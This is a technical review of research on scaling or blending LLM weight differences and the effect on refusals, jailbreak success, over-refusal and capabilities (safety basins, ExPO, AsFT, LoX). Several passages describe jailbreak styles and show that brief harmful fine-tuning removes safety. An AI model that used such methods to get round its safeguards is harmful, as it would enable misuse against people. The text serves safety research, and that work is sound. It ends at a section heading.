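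Hu and colleagues blended Qwen's weights along a straight line and a slightly curved one. At λ = 0.6, the two blends had nearly the same accuracy and calibration on every multiple-choice test, but on IFEval the curved blend scored 53.4% and the straight one 32.7%. Along the straight line, the IFEval score went from 43.3% to 27.0%, 50.1% and 32.7% at successive steps of 0.1 in λ. These swings suggest that something besides the weights was affecting the replies, such as where the model stopped writing.

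Gemma's calibration error on MMLU-Pro complicates this explanation. It rose by 0.103 between λ = 0.9 and 1 but by only 0.015 between 1 and 1.1, even though the model at 1.1 was also made by weight arithmetic. The released model is therefore not an outlier among the artificial ones. The set-up could still be responsible if Hu and colleagues prepared or ran the models past λ = 1 differently, and they did use a different merging method for those models.

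As a control, someone could build a λ = 1 model with the same merging software as the blends and test it with the same files and prompts. If it scored about 58 on ToxiGen, that would mean the set-up caused the jump. If it scored about 86, the change would be real, and blends at 0.95 and 0.99 would locate it.

### The line from LLaMA-2 to its chat version

To test refusals directly, Peng and colleagues divided the line from LLaMA-2-7B to LLaMA-2-7B-chat into 20 steps and counted how many of 80 harmful AdvBench requests each blend answered. They kept the prompt format the same along the whole line, using plain text in one run and the chat model's template in another. The template includes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's request.

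In both formats, the chat model was much safer than the pretrained one. With the chat template, blends near the chat model were as safe as the chat model. This surprised Peng and colleagues, because other researchers had broken safety tuning with a handful of training examples, which suggested that any change to a tuned model's weights would make it less safe.

The results near the pretrained model are less reliable because the keyword judge counted that model's echoes of the system prompt as refusals. It would have miscounted any echoes from blended models in the same way. The flat stretch near the chat model is less affected by this error because the chat model does refuse.

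### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues then asked whether the flat region extended in other directions. They took four tuned models (LLaMA-2-7B-chat, LLaMA-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5) and moved the weights along random directions, scaled so that α = 0.1 changed each layer by a tenth of its size. Each model kept refusing harmful requests within some distance of its original weights, beyond which refusals dropped almost in a single step. They called the safe region a "safety basin" and found it again with a second set of harmful requests. LLaMA-2-13B-chat had a wider basin than the 7B version.

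To compare models, they defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate), for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.

VISAGE averages 100 minus the attack success rate over points sampled along three random directions, leaving out points where every attack succeeds. If four sampled points had attack success rates of 0%, 0%, 10% and 50%, the score would be (100 + 100 + 90 + 50) / 4 = 85. Because of the exclusion, a narrow basin with vertical walls could score as well as a wide one. Peng and colleagues therefore describe VISAGE as a measure of average depth and leave width to future measures.

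VISAGE is a proposed forecast of how well a model's safety will survive further fine-tuning. LLaMA-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 on it and Vicuna scored 73.3. After training on ten harmful examples, LLaMA-2 answered 85.2% of the full set of 520 AdvBench requests and Vicuna answered 89.2%. After training on 100, they answered 95.4% and 96.7%. LLaMA-2 stayed slightly safer, as forecast, but this compares just two models, and both lost almost all of their safety. When the training data also included 100 safe examples, the attack success rate was 0.2% for LLaMA-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

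VISAGE also depends heavily on the prompt. Removing the default system prompt from an earlier version of Mistral cut its score from 74.1 to 20.8 without any change to its weights. Giving it LLaMA-2's system prompt raised the score to 85.7. A difference in prompt format between two points on a line could easily look like a large effect of λ.

Peng and colleagues thought the basin shape was unique to safety, because accuracy on three MMLU exam subjects varied gradually as they moved the weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well. They attribute the disagreement to scoring, because scores based on answer probabilities change smoothly, while pass-or-fail scores on the model's written answers stay level and then drop. They argue that the basin is not just an effect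 of pass-or-fail scoring, since inside it the model often reworded its solution and still reached the right answer.

The floor of the basin is also less flat than it looks in plots. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept a perfect safety score up to random noise of 0.001 per weight. Its coding accuracy fell from 88% with no noise to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The basin's width also depends on model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-parameter model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's.

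### Why random steps don't test the safety direction

A random step through billions of weights leaves λ almost unchanged. The distances that Chen and colleagues measured make this concrete. They put the edge of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's basin at noise of about 0.003 per weight. Over 7 billion weights, such a step has a length of

0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251.

The pretrained model lies 26 away from the tuned model, so a random step of length 251 is almost ten times as long as Δ. But the step's component along Δ is typically about 0.003, because its length is spread over billions of directions. It changes λ by about 0.003 / 26, or roughly 0.0001, compared with a change of 1 when going from the tuned model to the pretrained one.

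Random steps test whether safety behaviour persists under noise, such as the rounding errors from compressing a model. They give almost no information about the effect of scaling Δ up or down.

The same distances show that a model can be close to a tuned model without behaving like it. Chen and colleagues conclude that common kinds of fine-tuning preserve earlier abilities because they stay inside the basin. The pretrained model is also deep inside the basin if judged only by distance, but they excluded pretrained models from their tests because those models can't hold a conversation. A long-context version of Qwen lies 152 from the instruct model, about six times as far as the pretrained model is, and safety held along the line from the instruct model towards it until the edge of the random basin.

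They also prove a guarantee that holds for every direction. Let p be the average safety score of a model with random noise of size σ added to each weight. After any further change of length r to the weights, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at r = 0.0038. Moving Qwen from λ = 1 to 0.9 is a change of 2.6, nearly 700 times longer, so the guarantee is far too weak to cover any useful change in λ.

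### Directions in which the basin is narrow

Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction from each tuned model and found that even a very short step along it destroyed every ability they tested. Steps along fine-tuning directions did less damage than this but more than steps in random directions. The basin was narrower along the direction from training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, than in random directions. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction from training on harmful AdvBench examples, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

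A direction can be dangerous even if its training data contains no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues derived one direction from code with hidden security flaws and another from secure versions of the same code. The model kept its general knowledge equally well along both, but its refusals failed much sooner along the direction from insecure code.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful directions with Δ. It defined the "alignment direction" as the tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, and measured the longest step that kept a model safe.

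| Model | Along Δ | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the result a "narrow safety basin", long in the direction of Δ and thin across it. But the measure is the longest safe step in either direction, so the large values along Δ could come entirely from steps past the tuned model. If the pretrained model answers harmful requests, the basin must end somewhere between the tuned model and the pretrained one.

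Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that moving at right angles to Δ rapidly destroys safety. The random-direction experiments are evidence against this, because random directions are almost exactly at right angles to Δ and models tolerate long steps along them. The harmful direction's average cosine similarity with Δ was 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, so both are within half a degree of 90°. Yang and colleagues interpret the smaller figure as a sign that harmful training moves the weights very little along Δ. This is weak evidence, and the angle to Δ doesn't distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones.

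Their defence, AsFT, penalises the part of each fine-tuning update that is at right angles to Δ. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 0–20% of the data. The average share of unsafe replies fell from 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.1% with AsFT, and accuracy stayed about the same. Penalising movement along Δ instead brought no such improvement.

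This doesn't establish that Δ is a special direction. If nearly all of a typical update is at right angles to Δ, the penalty is close to a general penalty on moving the weights, while the alternative penalty restricts almost nothing. The better version of Lisa, an earlier defence that also limits how far the weights drift, left 14.5% of replies unsafe, which suggests that AsFT does more than keep updates small. But Lisa differs from AsFT in other ways, so a plain penalty on update size would be a fairer comparison.

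### A flat region beside one model and a drop beside others

LLaMA-2's refusals stayed level near the tuned model, while the ToxiGen scores of Gemma and Qwen dropped at the first step away from theirs. Both results could be correct, since the models and the tests differ. If "I cannot" is much more likely than "Sure" at λ = 1, a model's weights can move partway back toward the starting model without changing any reply. The margin between "hateful" and "not hateful" may be much smaller, in which case a slight shift would reverse many answers.

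The small size of the step makes a real collapse less plausible, at least for Qwen. Going from λ = 1 to 0.9 moves its weights by about 1% of the radius of the random basin. The ToxiGen score fell by 24.7 points over that step but changed by only about two points from 0.9 to 0. Some directions do have sharp drops this close, so the distance alone can't rule out a real collapse. But the identical scores at different values of λ and the erratic IFEval results make the test settings the more likely cause.

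The LLaMA-2 line is better evidence about refusals, although it comes from one model and a keyword judge. It does not support a proportional rise, because refusals levelled off before λ = 1. Larger values of λ are also hard to test on AdvBench, because LLaMA-2-7B-chat answered only one of the 520 requests, so a model pushed past λ = 1 could get visibly worse but hardly any better. Detecting an improvement would require stronger attacks, or a tuned model that still answers many harmful requests.

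## Extrapolating a short way past the tuned model

If a model was still improving when its training stopped, moving its weights further in the same direction might improve it a little more. ExPO, the extrapolation method whose α equals λ − 1, relies on this idea. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued for it in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* and tested it on preference-trained models. They first posted the paper under another title and revised some of the figures in the final 2025 version.

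### The argument for going further

Let S(λ) be the model's average score at position λ, on whatever measure the developer cares about. For a small step α past the tuned model,

S(1 + α) ≈ S(1) + α · S′(1),

where S′(1) is the slope at the tuned model, the rate at which the score changes as λ increases. The step helps if three premises hold:

1. Training stopped before the model reached the best score available to it.
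2. Δ points towards the remaining improvement, so the score is still rising along the line at λ = 1.
3. The step is short enough that the slope stays roughly the same throughout.

Even an undertrained model may not improve along Δ if its training path was curved.

Zheng and colleagues don't measure the slope at the tuned model. They use the slope at the starting model, and estimate it from the total gain that training produced:

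S(1 + α) ≈ S(1) + α · [S(1) − S(0)].

Training raised the score, so the bracket is positive and the formula always predicts a gain. This is too optimistic because the formula assumes a constant slope, and a score with a constant slope never peaks. Suppose the score is really 2λ − λ², which rises from 0 at the starting model to a peak of 1 at the tuned model. At λ = 1.3, the formula predicts 1.3, but the actual score is 0.91.

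If a model has been trained exactly to its optimum, the slope at λ = 1 is zero, so the premise that the score is still rising fails, and even a short step further lowers the score. If training went past the optimum, the slope is negative and the developer should move back towards the starting model. To support their approximation, Zheng and colleagues blended several preference-trained models with their SFT checkpoints and found that reward scores rose with λ between 0 and 1. The curve 2λ − λ² also rises over that range but peaks at λ = 1, so this result doesn't show that the score would keep rising beyond the tuned model.

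Whether a model has reached its optimum also depends on whether the measure is reward alone or the full RLHF objective, which is reward minus β times the KL divergence. At the optimum of that objective, the slope of the reward equals β times the slope of the divergence. The divergence normally keeps growing as λ increases, so the reward is still rising. Extrapolation can therefore raise the reward of a fully trained model by accepting more drift than the developer's choice of β allowed, which means a higher reward past λ = 1 doesn't prove that training ended too soon.

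### What ExPO gained

In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues started from an SFT version of Mistral-7B and trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 examples with preference labels from GPT-4. A full run took 478 steps. They also trained versions with 10%, 20% and 40% of those steps, and used a separate reward model to pick the best λ for each on 1,000 held-out instructions.

They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The SFT checkpoint had a win rate of 8.7%. The last two columns of the table compare the actual gain in reward score with the gain that the formula predicts from the scores at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

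| Share of training steps | Best λ | Win rate at λ = 1 | Win rate at best λ | Predicted reward gain | Actual reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 4.40 | 2.60 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 3.20 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Extrapolation raised the reward in every case, but by only 44% to 83% of the predicted amount. So even at the best λ, the reward rose more slowly past the tuned model than before it.

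The model given a fifth of the training had a win rate of 21.3% after extrapolation, compared with 17.3% for the fully trained model without it. The shorter run and the search for λ together took about 3 GPU hours, compared with 12 for the full run. But extrapolating the fully trained model raised its win rate to 20.2%, and a gap of about one point on 805 instructions is small. The extrapolated win rates also go up and down as training gets longer, which suggests that the result depends on the particular run. Zheng and colleagues think that the model picked up unwanted habits during longer training, such as giving long answers, and that extrapolation then amplified them.

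Even large values such as λ = 3.5 and λ = 9 don't move the weights very far, because Δ is short after so little training. If the weights moved in proportion to the number of steps, the four best models would lie at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.3 times the full run's distance from the SFT checkpoint. These are only rough estimates, since the paper gives the actual distance only for the full run. The gains also ended abruptly. The model with 40% of the training did best at λ = 1.5, but at 1.6 it scored below its own unextrapolated version.

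Extrapolation helped less after more training. With a fifth of the data, one pass of DPO gave a reward of 4.37, which extrapolation raised to 6.08. A second pass over the same data gave 4.93, which extrapolation raised only to 5.06. After a third pass, the tuned model's reward dropped to 4.47, and even λ = 1.1 brought no improvement. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Δ had become too long for the approximation. The drop from 4.93 to 4.47 also suggests that training had gone past its best point, in which case the slope was no longer positive.

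The reverse happened with AdaGrad, an optimiser that trained the model slowly here. The tuned model's reward was only 3.42, but extrapolating to λ = 16 raised it to 6.25, the highest score in that comparison.

### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to twelve open models, with between 1.8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had already finished training with DPO or RLHF. For each model, the researchers tried five values of λ from 1.1 to 1.5 and kept the one that scored highest on the reward model.

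All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose by between 0.3 and 4.5 points, with a median of about 2. Tulu-2-70B gained the most, going from 21.2% to 25.7%. MT-Bench scores rose by between 0.02 and 0.37. For seven of the models the best λ was 1.5, the largest value tried, so a larger value might have done better.

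These results are fairly convincing because the final tests used different instructions and a different judge from the search for λ. A further experiment is weaker evidence because its scores came from the same 1,000 instructions that Zheng and colleagues used to choose λ. It covered seven other preference-training methods, each applied to a Mistral and a LLaMA-3 model, and 13 of the 14 models improved. However, picking the best of five values on a test tends to produce some improvement on that test, and the smallest gain was 0.02.

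All of these are mainly gains in helpfulness, and refusal may not improve with them. If most of the preference data favours full and willing answers, extrapolation could even make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Pairs of models that failed

Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its SFT version lowered reward scores, and some of the extrapolated models had trouble ending their replies or inserted formatting tokens into them. Zheng and colleagues suspect that SFT teaches a model new things, including the chat format, and moves the weights too far for the approximation to hold. In one Mistral-based model, SFT had moved the weights about 28 times as far as DPO did afterwards. Going from λ = 1 to 1.5 on the SFT line would therefore move them about 14 times as far as DPO did.

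This failure matters for safety because many developers withhold the SFT checkpoint. Without it, the weight change from SFT can't be separated from the changes made by later training. Anyone who scales up the difference between the pretrained and final models therefore also scales up the SFT change, which is the extrapolation that failed here.

Storm-7B's output collapsed at λ = 1.1, even though its Δ came from preference training (three rounds of DPO). Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the reward model used in its training. An earlier version of their paper also reports failures with pairs of models that were trained separately, rather than one from the other. No training run produced the Δ between such models, so there is little reason to expect improvement from extending it.

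Extrapolation can work between separately trained models if they differ in only one respect. For *Correctness vs Efficiency*, researchers at Meta trained two copies of one SFT checkpoint to write code. One copy (λ = 0) was rewarded for passing small tests, so it often wrote slow programs. The other (λ = 1) had to pass every test to earn its reward. Past λ = 1, programs exceeded their time or memory limits less often than either copy's did, but they gave more wrong answers. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat up to λ = 1.5. On the 141 problems that the λ = 1 and λ = 2 models both solved, the λ = 2 model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. A second pair of models, which differed in how varied their answers were, blended smoothly but gained little from extrapolation. A safety version would train two copies under lenient and strict safety rewards, and would need to check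 whether suppressing one kind of failure increased another.

### An artificial language with unsafe requests

Jain and colleagues ran the most direct test of extrapolated safety tuning. They worked mainly with a small transformer trained from scratch on an artificial language, which let them define exactly what counted as an unsafe request or a jailbreak (an input built to get around refusal).

Each input contains two task symbols followed by 15 to 25 text symbols. Each task symbol stands for a fixed substitution that replaces every text symbol with another, and the model must apply both substitutions in turn. Whether a request is safe depends on the combination of task and text, just as "design" is harmless before "a bicycle" but not before "a bomb". Eight of the ten tasks are safe with text from one part of the language's grammar, but only two are safe with text from the other part. Safety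 tuning teaches the model to answer unsafe combinations with a special null symbol, which serves as a refusal, and to keep carrying out the safe ones.

Jain and colleagues built several kinds of jailbreak in this language. One pairs an unsafe task with a safe one, like a harmful request that also asks the model to begin with "Sure, here's". Another mixes safe and unsafe text. A third replaces a task symbol used in safety tuning with a synonym that wasn't, like a harmful request in another language. After DPO at the higher of two learning rates, the mixed-text jailbreaks succeeded 97.2% of the time and the paired-task ones 31.5%.

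### How scaling could strengthen refusal

Jain and colleagues then looked at how safety tuning had changed the model's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token's activations separately. Let W be one of these weight matrices before safety tuning and ΔW the change that safety tuning made to it. For an input vector a, the layer at position λ computes

Wa + λ · ΔWa.

In the last two of the model's six blocks, ΔWa was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. The change pushed activations mostly in directions that W could barely produce by itself, so the signal it added to unsafe inputs was distinctive.

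A layer with two inputs and two outputs illustrates the idea and its limits. Suppose W passes on only the first input, and ΔW passes on only the second, which carries the evidence of harm. The model refuses when the second output exceeds 0.12. If a whole model worked like this, raising λ would strengthen refusal and change little else, as they hypothesised.

| Request | Input | Second output at λ = 1 | At λ = 1.5 | Effect of extrapolation |
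|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | refused either way |
| Partly disguised jailbreak | (1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.15 | now refused |
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | (1, 0.09) | 0.09 | 0.135 | now refused by mistake |
| Fully disguised jailbreak | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | answered either way |

The fully disguised jailbreak produces no signal for λ to multiply. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks in their artificial language came close to this case, because their activations resembled those of safe inputs and ΔW had little effect on them. ΔW had about the same effect on the mixed-text attack as on safe inputs.

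Some of these findings carried over to real language models. Jain and colleagues compared the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. Activations for safe and unsafe instructions were more clearly separated in the chat models, especially in the later layers.

### Jailbreaks past the tuned model

To test extrapolation, Jain and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and from 1.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. With supervised safety tuning, jailbreaks on the small transformer succeeded less often past the tuned model (λ = 1), and performance on safe tasks stayed about the same. A null answer to a safe input counts as an error, so over-refusal probably stayed low. The paper plots these results as curves but does not state the size of the improvement.

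The same steps brought no such improvement after DPO or unlearning. This fits ExPO's pattern of larger gains for less trained models, since supervised tuning was the weakest of the three methods. DPO still left room for improvement, with one jailbreak succeeding 97.2% of the time, but ΔW probably had so little effect on the remaining successful jailbreaks that there was almost nothing to amplify.

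The gap between safe and unsafe activations, by contrast, kept widening up to λ = 1.5 after all three kinds of tuning, so a wider gap is not a reliable sign that jailbreaks will fail. Jain and colleagues also found a widening gap when they followed the line from Llama-2-7B through its chat version to λ = 1.5, but they didn't test jailbreaks there, so their evidence that extrapolation improves robustness comes only from the small transformer.

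Adding a multiple of the Δ from a stronger method, such as unlearning, to the model with supervised safety tuning also made jailbreaks less successful and preserved the model's performance on safe inputs. A developer with a weakly tuned model might therefore do better by adding another method's Δ than by extrapolating further along the model's own.

### Refusals that survive further training

Extrapolation may also make refusals harder to remove. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tuned LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on 65,600 human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They then used a singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into components, ordered from largest to smallest, and extrapolated only the top six. Six was the smallest number that, added to the starting model, gave nearly the same attack success rate as the tuned model. The extrapolated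 weights are

W_start + ΔW + 1.25 · (top six components of ΔW),

which puts those components at λ = 2.25 and leaves the rest at λ = 1.

Perin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five datasets, with and without this step beforehand, and measured how often it then answered harmful requests.

| Later training data | Attack success rate without extrapolation | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 11% | 0% |
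| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Identity shifting (casts the model as an obedient assistant) | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Pure Bad (harmful examples) | 63% | 9% |

The extrapolated model learned the new tasks about as well as the model without extrapolation. It scored 36.5% on GSM8K, compared with 37.1%, and its helpfulness score after training on Dolly was slightly higher. Mixing safety examples into the later training worked better than extrapolation against Alpaca, Dolly and identity shifting, but it left an attack success rate of 57% after Pure Bad. It also requires control over the later training, which a developer loses after releasing the weights.

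Perin and colleagues attribute the benefit to a flatter region of weights, where small changes do less damage to safety. A larger margin of refusal over compliance could have the same effect. Suppose "I cannot" and "Sure" start with equal scores, safety tuning puts "I cannot" 2 points ahead, and later training takes away 3 points. The model then complies. At λ = 2.25, the lead before later training would be 4.5 points if it grew in proportion to λ, so the model would still refuse after losing 3.

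These attack success rates measure how well refusals last, not whether the extrapolated model resists jailbreaks better at release. The accuracy and helpfulness scores also don't rule out over-refusal at release, because training on ordinary tasks may have removed it before the test.

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and few tests of refusal, jailbreaks or over-refusal past λ = 1 have used models from 2025 and 2026. Two recent methods strengthen refusal by editing weights, though not along Δ. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) derives a direction from the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and builds it permanently into the weights. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reinforces the attention heads and neurons that detect harmful requests and trigger refusals. Both report better resistance to jailbreaks, so it is plausible that refusal in current models can be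 strengthened without retraining, though not necessarily by scaling Δ.

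## Extrapolating too far

A score that is still rising at the tuned model can peak soon afterwards. Suppose a model's score at position λ is

S(λ) = 4λ − 1.5λ².

The starting model scores 0 and the tuned model scores 2.5. The score peaks at about 2.67 at λ = 4/3, returns to 2.5 at λ = 5/3, and falls to 2 at λ = 2, so any λ above 5/3 gives a worse model than the tuned one.

The slope at the tuned model is 1, so a small step helps. Following that slope to λ = 2 would predict a score of 3.5, far above the actual 2. How long a step is safe depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself falls. If the slope is g at the tuned model and falls by c per unit of λ, then

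S(1 + α) = S(1) + gα − (c/2)α².

This peaks at α = g/c and loses the whole gain by α = 2g/c. In the example, g = 1 and c = 3. If c were 30, the slope at the tuned model would be the same, but the gain would be gone by λ = 1.07.

Scoring blends of the starting and tuned models gives a rough estimate of the curvature. In the example, the first half of the line from the starting model to the tuned one adds 1.625 to the score, and the second half adds 0.875, which is 0.75 less. If each further half-unit of λ adds 0.75 less than the one before, the next two change the score by +0.125 and −0.625, which gives the correct values at λ = 1.5 and λ = 2.

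Real models may not follow a parabola, though. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated a model with 40% of the full DPO training, its reward peaked at λ = 1.5, but at λ = 1.6 it was below its level before extrapolation. A parabola with the same peak would have stayed above that level until λ = 2.

### Gemma-3-12B past its tuned weights

Hu and colleagues extended the line from the pretrained Gemma-3-12B through its instruction-tuned version to λ = 2. All columns of the table except the last give accuracy in per cent. "Hard maths" is the hardest level of the MATH problems, and BBH is a set of reasoning tasks.

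| λ | IFEval | Hard maths | BBH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 54.3 | 34.7 | 42.4 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 33.6 | 39.8 | 0.533 |
| 1.1 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 32.6 | 38.4 | 0.548 |
| 1.2 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 61.7 | 32.3 | 36.7 | 0.565 |
| 1.4 | 64.5 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 0.591 |
| 1.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 57.2 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 0.608 |
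| 1.6 | 50.5 | 21.4 | 53.7 | 29.2 | 26.0 | 0.624 |
| 1.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 43.6 | 27.9 | 17.8 | 0.670 |
| 2.0 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 31.7 | 24.7 | 11.6 | 0.672 |

No score improved at any λ above 1. By λ = 2 the model followed fewer instructions and solved fewer hard maths problems than the pretrained model. Its scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro were close to chance, which is 25% for GPQA (four options) and 10% for MMLU-Pro (ten options).

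Performance declined slowly at first, although Hu and colleagues call amplifying task vectors "fundamentally destructive". At λ = 1.1, no accuracy score had dropped by more than two points. Instruction following lost 18 points between λ = 1 and 1.5, then another 48 between 1.5 and 2. The hard maths score initially followed the same pattern as the worked example. A parabola that peaks at λ = 1 and loses 76(λ − 1)² points matches the first two steps and predicts a loss of 19 points at λ = 1.5, where the actual loss was 22. Beyond that, the score fell faster than the parabola predicts.

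The decline beyond λ = 1 was partly predictable from the blends below it. Along the straight line, instruction following rose by 12.2, 7.4 and 2.0 points in the last three steps of 0.1 before the tuned model. The gain shrank by about 5 points each time, so continuing the trend would give a loss of about 3 points at λ = 1.1. The actual loss was 1.7. The MMLU-Pro score peaked near λ = 0.4 and was already falling at the tuned model, so there was no reason to expect a gain from going further.

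Calibration worsened as λ rose to 1, the tuned model, and kept worsening beyond it. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. On MMLU-Pro, this gives an average confidence of 45% for the pretrained Gemma, 93% for the tuned one and 79% at λ = 2. Calibration error therefore grew up to λ = 1 because the model became more confident, and grew after that because accuracy fell faster than confidence.

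These results are for one model and don't cover safety, because Hu and colleagues ran ToxiGen and WMDP only from λ = 0 to 1.

### Why shorter differences could be extended

ExPO, by contrast, improved all twelve of the released models that Zheng and colleagues tried it on. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SFT checkpoint | pretrained model |
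| Training included in Δ | DPO or RLHF | everything after pretraining |
| λ | best of five values from 1.1 to 1.5 | nine values from 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Main measures | judges' preferences between answers | accuracy, instruction following, calibration |

The range of λ explains why Gemma's losses became so large, but not why Gemma was already getting worse between 1.1 and 1.5. Choosing the best λ for each model also makes ExPO look slightly better than it is, though doing so would not have helped Gemma on these tests, where every value above 1 gave worse results than the tuned model.

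The choice of measure probably isn't the main reason either, because extrapolation can leave performance on demanding, automatically checked tasks intact. Zheng and colleagues also tested the extrapolated models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, and average scores rose slightly overall. *Correctness vs Efficiency* extended the line between two models trained from one SFT checkpoint, and the share of coding problems solved stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to 1.5.

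That leaves the starting model and the size of Δ as possible causes. Zheng and colleagues saw extrapolation fail when they started from a pretrained model, which agrees with the Gemma result. This suggests that the problem is a Δ measured from a pretrained model, either because of what the early training stages teach or because they move the weights so far.

Hu and colleagues don't give the length of Gemma's Δ, but the norms Shiromani measured for other models show how much these lengths can differ. Going from λ = 1 to 1.1 on Olmo-3-7B's SFT line would move the weights about 15 times the full length of the longest DPO difference. Moving the same distance on that DPO line would require a λ of about 16.

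The distance the weights move is still an imperfect guide to damage. The weights that Wei and colleagues predicted for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were 2.7 times as far from the starting model as the actual trained weights, with no loss in mathematical performance. Gemma's displacement at λ = 2 was only twice its trained length, yet the model could solve almost no hard maths problems. The same multiple of Δ can be harmless after one kind of training and severely damaging after another.

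Model size also seems to matter, since models with 7 billion parameters had a narrower stable range than those with 32 billion in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. Researchers could help separate these explanations by taking a model with public checkpoints from every stage, extending each stage's Δ by the same absolute distance, and running the same tests. If the SFT line still did worse, the content of SFT would be the more likely cause.

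### A comparison from driving simulation

Whether extrapolation fails can also depend on which weight difference is extended. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) generated traffic for testing self-driving systems. They fine-tuned two copies of a model that predicts how vehicles move, rewarding one mainly for dangerous encounters and the other mainly for realistic driving. Extrapolating along the line between the two copies quickly produced unstable models, and the reward dropped sharply. Models stayed stable further out when the extrapolation instead added multiples of one copy's task vector, which is the difference between its weights and those of the shared pretrained model.

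Their equations suggest why. At λ = 1.5 on the line from the realistic copy to the aggressive one, the weights are

θ_pretrained + 1.5Δ_aggressive − 0.5Δ_realistic.

Adding half of the aggressive copy's task vector to that copy gives the same expression without the last term. Direct extrapolation therefore reverses whatever only the realistic copy had learned. Its step can also be longer, and would be about 1.4 times as long if the two task vectors were equally long and at right angles, so part of the difference in stability could come from distance alone.

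The two copies differed only in how training weighted the rewards, much like the pair in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, which could be extrapolated a long way. A carefully matched pair of lenient and strict safety models might therefore behave like either of these pairs.

### Refusal, over-refusal and broken output

When attack success falls as λ rises above 1, the model may be refusing harmful requests more reliably, refusing more requests of every kind, or no longer writing coherent text. The hypothetical results below are for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Each cell gives the number of requests the model answered, refused and met with incoherent text.

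| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 20 / 80 / 0 | 95 / 5 / 0 |
| Extrapolated, stronger refusal | 5 / 95 / 0 | 94 / 6 / 0 |
| Extrapolated, over-refusal | 5 / 95 / 0 | 40 / 60 / 0 |
| Extrapolated, incoherent | 5 / 10 / 85 | 8 / 2 / 90 |

With a judge that looks for harmful content, all three extrapolated models have an attack success rate of 5%. Replies to harmful requests don't distinguish the first two models. Counting refusals of harmless requests identifies the over-refusing model, but it also makes the incoherent model look best, because only two of its replies count as refusals.

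Gemma's results past λ = 1 suggest lost ability rather than over-refusal. Its multiple-choice score is close to guessing, and refusals can't explain that because the model only has to rank fixed options. The IFEval scores alone couldn't distinguish the two explanations, because a refusal also breaks most of the constraints in a prompt.

The coding study, *Correctness vs Efficiency*, labelled every program as correct, too slow or memory-intensive, wrong, or unreadable. At extreme values of λ, the models solved fewer problems because they ran out of tokens before finishing an answer, so unreadable output rose sharply. The share of problems solved would not have revealed this cause on its own.

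A flat average can also hide changes in individual cases. In the same study, the models solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every λ tested, 28.5% at none, and the other 47.2% at only some values. Similarly, an attack success rate could stay level while a model began refusing some harmful requests and answering others that it used to refuse.

### Over-refusal from a stronger safety signal

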